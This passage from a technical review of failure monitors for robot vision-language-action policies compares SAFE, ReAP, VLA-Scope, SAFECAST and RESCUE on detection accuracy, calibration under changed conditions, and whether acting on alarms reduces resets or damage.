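The probe has about 2,000 parameters and takes 0.026 milliseconds to run. On the six simulated tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.91 for whole runs, close to SAFE's 0.93, and 0.90 on new tasks, the same as SAFE. It was worse than SAFE at identifying which steps belonged to the failure (0.79 against 0.89). With false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it caught 64% of failures by the end of the run, compared with 77% for SAFE's feed-forward detector.

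Part of this score depends only on elapsed time. At step 150 in the example, the expected remainder is −0.5, so the score is about 0.5 even if the probe estimates that the task is complete. If successful runs end early and failed ones continue to a time limit, elapsed time alone can separate many of them. It would also count against a robot that had paused to let someone pass.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran each of six tasks 20 times on a real arm. They report an overall AUROC of 0.78 for the probe in telling failed steps from normal ones, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect's logpZO. But the plain averages of the six task scores in their table are 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO, so the ranking depends on how the scores are combined. The probe did worst at pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any, where it scored 0.26. They suggest that spills are partly random and too small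 in the image to change the activations much. The robot may also spill beans without falling behind schedule.

### Scoring an action before the robot takes it

The scores described so far cover only what has already happened in a run. ReAP also scores what the robot is about to do. Unlike the other monitors here, it uses its own small world model, with an encoder built on the frozen DINOv2 network, instead of reading the VLA's activations.

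Liu and colleagues first train the encoder together with a detector that outputs a risk between 0 and 1 for the current image. The target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises linearly from 0 to 1 during a failed one, so the early steps of a failed run count as mostly normal. They then freeze both networks and train the predictor, which takes the current latent state and up to ten actions proposed by the policy and predicts the resulting latent state. The detector scores the risk of that predicted state. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its threshold.

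The table shows results for OpenVLA on LIBERO. Missed failures count as alarms at 100% of the run. Time-weighted accuracy gives more credit for earlier alarms on failed runs and penalises false alarms.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.77 | 33% | 0.70 |
| ReAP, current image only | 0.74 | 45% | 0.67 |
| ReAP, predicted state only | 0.76 | 41% | 0.68 |
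| FIPER | 0.81 | 81% | 0.56 |
| SAFE, feed-forward, rising labels | 0.69 | 64% | 0.62 |
| SAFE, feed-forward, original labels | 0.80 | 93% | 0.50 |

ReAP's strength is early warning. FIPER and the original SAFE classified more runs correctly, but their alarms came near the end of the run. In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with their own rising labels, which made its alarms earlier but less accurate.

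Prediction added little over looking at the current image. For π0, predicting one step ahead worked almost as well as predicting ten (0.75 against 0.76). The predictor does use the proposed actions, since replacing them with actions from another run of the same task lowered its time-weighted accuracy from 0.68 to 0.62. ReAP's predictor and current-image detector are more useful together because each catches some failures the other misses. In one test with 75 failed OpenVLA runs, both raised an alarm in 41, only the predictor in 17, and only the current-image detector in 4.

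On a real two-armed robot, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. It was best or tied for best on every task, though two other methods reached 0.89 on the plates. The predictor added 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needed to choose its actions.

### What a high score means

These scores rely on correlations learned from past runs, so a score can be high because the robot has made a mistake or because the scene resembles others in which this policy usually fails. SAFE's alarms after the first step probably reflect the scene, since the robot had hardly moved. Suppose a policy fails in 80% of runs with a pot and 20% of runs with a book, and both tasks are equally common. A score based only on whether the pot was present would have an AUROC of 0.80, although it would be the same for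 a dropped pot as for one placed correctly. In Gu and colleagues' real-arm tests, every task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so recognising the task alone wouldn't help predict failure. SAFE's AUROC of 0.87 on familiar tasks there suggests that it detects more than task difficulty, but its 0.64 on new tasks suggests that much of what it learned doesn't transfer.

The score isn't a probability of failure either, and the conformal threshold bounds only false alarms. If a policy fails in 5% of its runs, a monitor that catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms in 15% of successful runs will produce about 183 alarms in 1,000 runs, of which only 40 will be for real failures. In most of the tests, failures were much more common than 5%.

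Task failure also differs from harm. In most of OpenVLA's failures in Gu and colleagues' tests, the arm froze or shook in place, which may do no damage. A run could count as a success even if the robot knocks over a glass on its way to placing a plate correctly, though Bhardwaj and colleagues defined success in three of their real tasks as moving or pouring something without spilling it. Engineers could train SAFE on labels for harm in the same way, but they would need recordings of the harm, as they did for the candy-bag filter.

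Finally, the monitor doesn't provide an action for the robot to take, whereas a safety value function comes with a fallback policy. A high failure score could mean that a cup is slipping and a firmer grip would save it, or that the cup is already on the floor. Gu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help. Stopping is reasonable for an arm holding a spoon above a table, but if the arm is holding a tilted jug, liquid will keep pouring out after it stops.

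## Whether alarms hold up in new conditions and help when acted on

Operators need a failure monitor most when conditions have changed since it was trained and calibrated, for example after a camera has been moved. Tests of SAFE and other monitors that read a policy's activations have mostly used new tasks in otherwise familiar conditions. Newer experiments also change the conditions, and one measures whether acting on the alarms helps.

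### Seven kinds of change

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested the OpenVLA policy on ten simulated tasks under seven kinds of change, with 200 runs for each. The policy failed in 649 of the 1,400 runs. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% with a new layout of objects to 77.5% with a new camera position, and every kind of change produced both successes and failures. A monitor that only detects unusual conditions therefore can't predict which runs will fail.

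The monitor VLA-Scope has two stages. Before the robot moves, one classifier uses the embeddings of the first image and the instruction to decide whether conditions are unusual, and a second classifier names the kind of change. The first classifier wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary cases.

| Change | Detected | Kind named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 100% | 97% |
| Robot's starting position | 94% | 88% |
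| Background | 91% | 95% |
| Image noise | 89% | 90% |
| Wording of the instruction | 85% | 100% |
| Lighting | 73% | 84% |
| Layout of objects | 61% | 85% |

The second stage runs only if the first detects a change. It would have given no risk score in 216 of the 1,400 runs, 45 of which failed.

From the tenth action onward, the second stage estimates the risk of failure from 53 numbers. Seven encode the predicted kind of change. Fourteen summarise the commands so far: the average size of the movements and rotations along each axis, how much they change from one step to the next, and how the gripper opens and closes. The last 32 come from OpenVLA's final layer, which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers at each step. VLA-Scope averages these vectors from step 10 to the present and compresses the average. It then computes

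risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

where x contains the 53 numbers after rescaling, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The predicted kind of change adds a fixed amount to b + w·x for the whole run. It can raise the risk for every run with a moved camera, but it doesn't change how the monitor interprets the arm's movements.

Zhu and colleagues trained SAFE and ActProbe on the same runs. ActProbe is a recurrent network that uses the size and consistency of a robot's actions. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure on held-out tasks.

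| Monitor | After 30 actions | After 60 actions |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ActProbe | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SAFE, feed-forward | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The accumulated internal vectors contributed most to VLA-Scope's advantage. Its AUROC after 60 actions fell to 0.79 without them and to 0.83 without the action features. The predicted kind of change added little, since the action features alone scored 0.78, close to the 0.79 without the internal vectors.

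These scores pool all seven kinds of change, so they don't show how much each monitor degrades under a moved camera or dim light. They also don't show how the monitors would perform on a new kind of change, because all of them were trained on examples of all seven.

### When the monitor meets a different change

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a monitor on a type of image change it wasn't trained on. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations to recognise the last steps before a failure. It separated these steps from others within failed runs with the rectangle, with an AUROC of 0.97. When they instead shifted the image sideways or vertically, as if the camera were shaking, the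 same classifier's AUROC was 0.69.

Even this comparison may be too favourable, because the test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs. But it shows that a monitor can lose most of its accuracy when the type of visual disturbance changes.

The best signal can also depend on the policy. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared six monitoring methods on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that repeats simulated household tasks under changed conditions. One method, STAC, samples many plans at each step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones. It had the highest area under the precision–recall curve of the six on the policy X-VLA (1.00, a perfect score) and the lowest on π0.5 (0.45). This measure depends partly on how often each policy fails, but that doesn't explain why STAC ranked first on one policy and last on the other.

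### A threshold set under the old camera

A monitor can become useless if all its scores shift, even if it still ranks runs as well as before. Suppose the highest score in a successful run is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20, and in a failed run anywhere between 18 and 28. A threshold of 19.5 gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs and catches 85% of failures. Then someone moves the camera, and the scores either all rise by 3 or all fall by 3.

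| Scores after the move | False alarms | Failures caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 85% | 0.98 |
| 3 higher | 35% | 100% | 0.98 |
| 3 lower | 0% | 55% | 0.98 |

The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. The conformal bound on false alarms no longer applies because the new runs aren't exchangeable with the calibration runs. A threshold that adapts during operation could follow the change, but it might need many runs because the outcome of each run is known only at the end.

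*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an extreme case of false alarms in new conditions. A robot had to close a box, and a detector used the embeddings from the policy's encoder. With familiar boxes, the detector raised no alarm in 98% of successful runs. With boxes scaled to unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but the detector raised an alarm in every run.

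False alarms can be frequent even when conditions don't change if engineers calibrate on single steps. Mahato and Ren set their threshold so that 5% of the steps in ordinary runs scored above it. Warnings were active only 2.6% of the time but started an average of 3.3 times per run. Similarly, in VLA-Scope, 13% of the runs that would succeed had a risk above 0.5 after 60 actions, but 51% had crossed that level at least once by then, so a robot that stopped at the first crossing would have interrupted about half of its successful runs.

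### Adding changed scenes to training and calibration

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares SAFE for new conditions by adding objects to the scene that don't matter for the task, or by rewording the instruction, for example from "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". It then runs the policy again and adds the new runs to the data used to train the detector, calibrate its threshold, or both.

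The detectors were tested under stronger changes, on LIBERO-Plus and on a real arm with new objects, clutter and lighting. The table gives F1 scores with thresholds set for 5% false alarms. Failures are the positive class, and the last column gives the score of a detector that raises an alarm in every run.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | Changed scenes in training | In calibration | In both | Alarm in every run |
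|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Training on changed scenes helped in all four settings, whereas using them only for calibration slightly lowered every score. The camera example suggests that calibrating on more varied runs can raise the alarm threshold, which can reduce false alarms but may make the detector miss more failures. If half of the successful calibration runs have detector scores 3 points higher, the threshold for 5% false alarms overall rises from 19.5 to 22, and the detector catches 60% of failures under the old camera instead of 85%.

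The version with changed scenes in both had a higher F1 score than SAFE in every test condition, averaged over nine threshold settings from 10% to 90%. On the real arm with π0, its average was 0.54, compared with 0.41 for SAFE and 0.73 for raising an alarm on every run. Constant alarms get a high F1 score there because most of the runs failed, but they can't distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed.

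Adding more kinds of change didn't reliably help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues used altered lighting, table surfaces and sentence structures, the detectors generally did worse than with just extra objects and reworded instructions. The researchers acknowledge that performance may still drop under changes they didn't include, and that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee.

### Going back to a saved state

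An alarm can be correct and still come too late or prompt a response that makes things worse. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot and its policy every eight or ten steps. It can later restore any saved state and try different responses from exactly the same situation.

They compare two responses. In the first, the policy continues. In the second, a fixed script freezes the arm, lowers it and opens the gripper if it was closing on something, then pulls the arm back before the policy resumes. Each attempt must succeed within what remains of the run's 220 steps. Small random disturbances make the attempts differ, so the share that succeeds estimates the chance of success.

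A state counts as recoverable if at least one available response has a chance of success that is cautiously estimated at 50% or more. With 16 attempts, at least 10 have to succeed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call this action-conditioned recoverability, because it depends on what the robot can do next. For example, if a gripper has closed beside a cup, continuing may be hopeless, but opening the gripper and trying again may work.

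OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, failed in 66 of 481 runs on LIBERO-Plus. Of these failures, 14 contained a recoverable state if the policy could only continue, and 34 did if the script was also available. With the script, the typical last chance of recovery came at step 64 instead of step 44. The other 32 failures had no recoverable state under either response, so even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have prevented them.

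The script didn't help every policy. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures contained a recoverable state whether the robot ran the script or the policy continued. For OpenVLA-OFT weakened by random disturbances to its actions, the script was worse than continuing. In one such condition, 41 of 87 failures contained a recoverable state with the script, compared with 51 when the policy continued.

Each monitor usually raised its alarms after the last state from which continuing would have worked. But alarms raised at random times were also late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, because the chance to recover often passed early.

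### The price of a false alarm

The robot can also abandon a run, reset the scene and start again. This saves time if the run was going to fail but wastes it otherwise. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore calculate the cost to completion, which is the average total for finishing the task once, including failed attempts and resets. They count a reset as 1 and a typical successful run as 0.1. A failed run lasts all 220 steps and counts as 0.23, plus the reset that follows.

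With OpenVLA-OFT, stopping a run that would have succeeded adds about as much time as 1.24 resets. This includes the reset and the expected time to complete a new attempt, minus the time saved by stopping early. The table applies these figures to 1,000 runs, of which 137 would fail. It compares a perfect detector, which identifies every failure immediately, with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for a while.

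| | Perfect detector | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped | 137 | 121 |
| Steps saved per stopped failure | 220 | 87 |
| Total saving, in resets | 31 | 11 |
| False alarms that would cancel the saving | 25 | 9 |
| Actual false alarms | – | 63 |

Even the perfect detector would lose its advantage if it stopped more than about 3% of successful runs. The simple monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7%, above the 5% its threshold was meant to give and far above the 1% at which it would break even. Acting on its alarms increased resets per completed task by 0.08, or 28%, compared with never intervening.

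The result depends less than one might expect on how much weight a reset is given. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a successful run as worth half as much as avoiding a reset, intervening still led to a worse overall outcome than doing nothing.

### How the ranking of monitors changed

They also tested a monitor that responds to abrupt changes in the robot's commands, one that measures disagreement between sampled actions, and two detectors modelled on SAFE. They evaluated each monitor on up to four sets of runs, giving 15 combinations of monitor and run set. Results on five measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. One of these was VLA-FAIL's measure of how early a monitor detects failures for a given precision. But none of the 15 combinations reliably lowered the cost to completion.

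The SAFE-style detectors passed all five measures every time. The two simpler monitors usually failed one of them, a test on only the early part of each run. But with OpenVLA-OFT, acting on one SAFE-style detector's alarms added 0.50 resets per completed task, compared with 0.08 for the monitor of barely moving arms and 0.06 for the monitor of abrupt commands. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run still going at step 168 added only 0.004. The SAFE-style detector ranked failures well, but its threshold, set for 5% false alarms, produced 26.5% on new tasks, much like the shifted scores in the camera example. Its test was also harder, because the simpler monitors had calibration runs from the same tasks.

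Some of the favourable results were also inflated, because only failed runs lasted the full 220 steps and a run's length could therefore reveal that it had failed. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues removed this clue, the AUROC of the barely-moving monitor fell from 0.98 to 0.64.

Triggering the recovery script instead of a reset after an alarm reduced the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but with the two stronger policies, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. Alarms were more useful when failures were common. With the weakened policy, a SAFE-style detector did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest gain was 0.04 resets per task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed.

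### Predicting a failure and preventing one

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found the same problem in AI agents that answer questions and use software tools. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

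so intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a simulated household benchmark, it rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes. The failure rate therefore had to exceed 0.56/0.68, or 82%, for intervention to help. It was about 89%, and success rose slightly. On a question-answering benchmark where one agent normally succeeded 64% of the time, warnings and retries reduced this to 39% at best, although the model that predicted failures had an overall AUROC of 0.94.

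High accuracy alone can't establish a safety benefit, because AUROC doesn't include r or d, which depend on what the robot does after the alarm and how well its policy handles the interruption.

Stopping is easier to justify when failure causes damage. RESCUE's failures were all timeouts in simulation, and its calculation includes only time and resets. By the same calculation as before, each failure would also have to cause damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets for the simple monitor to break even, if every alarm came in time to prevent the damage. If only a quarter of the alarms came in time, the damage would have to be equivalent to about 3.3 resets. A broken vase could easily be worse than 3.3 resets, so a monitor that wastes time when failures are harmless could still be worth having near fragile objects.

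Calling a person can also make false alarms less disruptive, because the person can look at the scene and let a good run continue. The simple monitor would raise 184 alarms in 1,000 runs, including the 63 false ones. If the person always judged correctly, checking would be worthwhile as long as each call took less than about 6% of the effort of a reset. This is plausible for someone already watching the robot, but less so for someone who has to walk across a building.

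Seligmann and colleagues say early alarms can be used to call in a person or switch to a safe fallback. They warn that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and that safety around people can't depend on the monitor's predictions alone.
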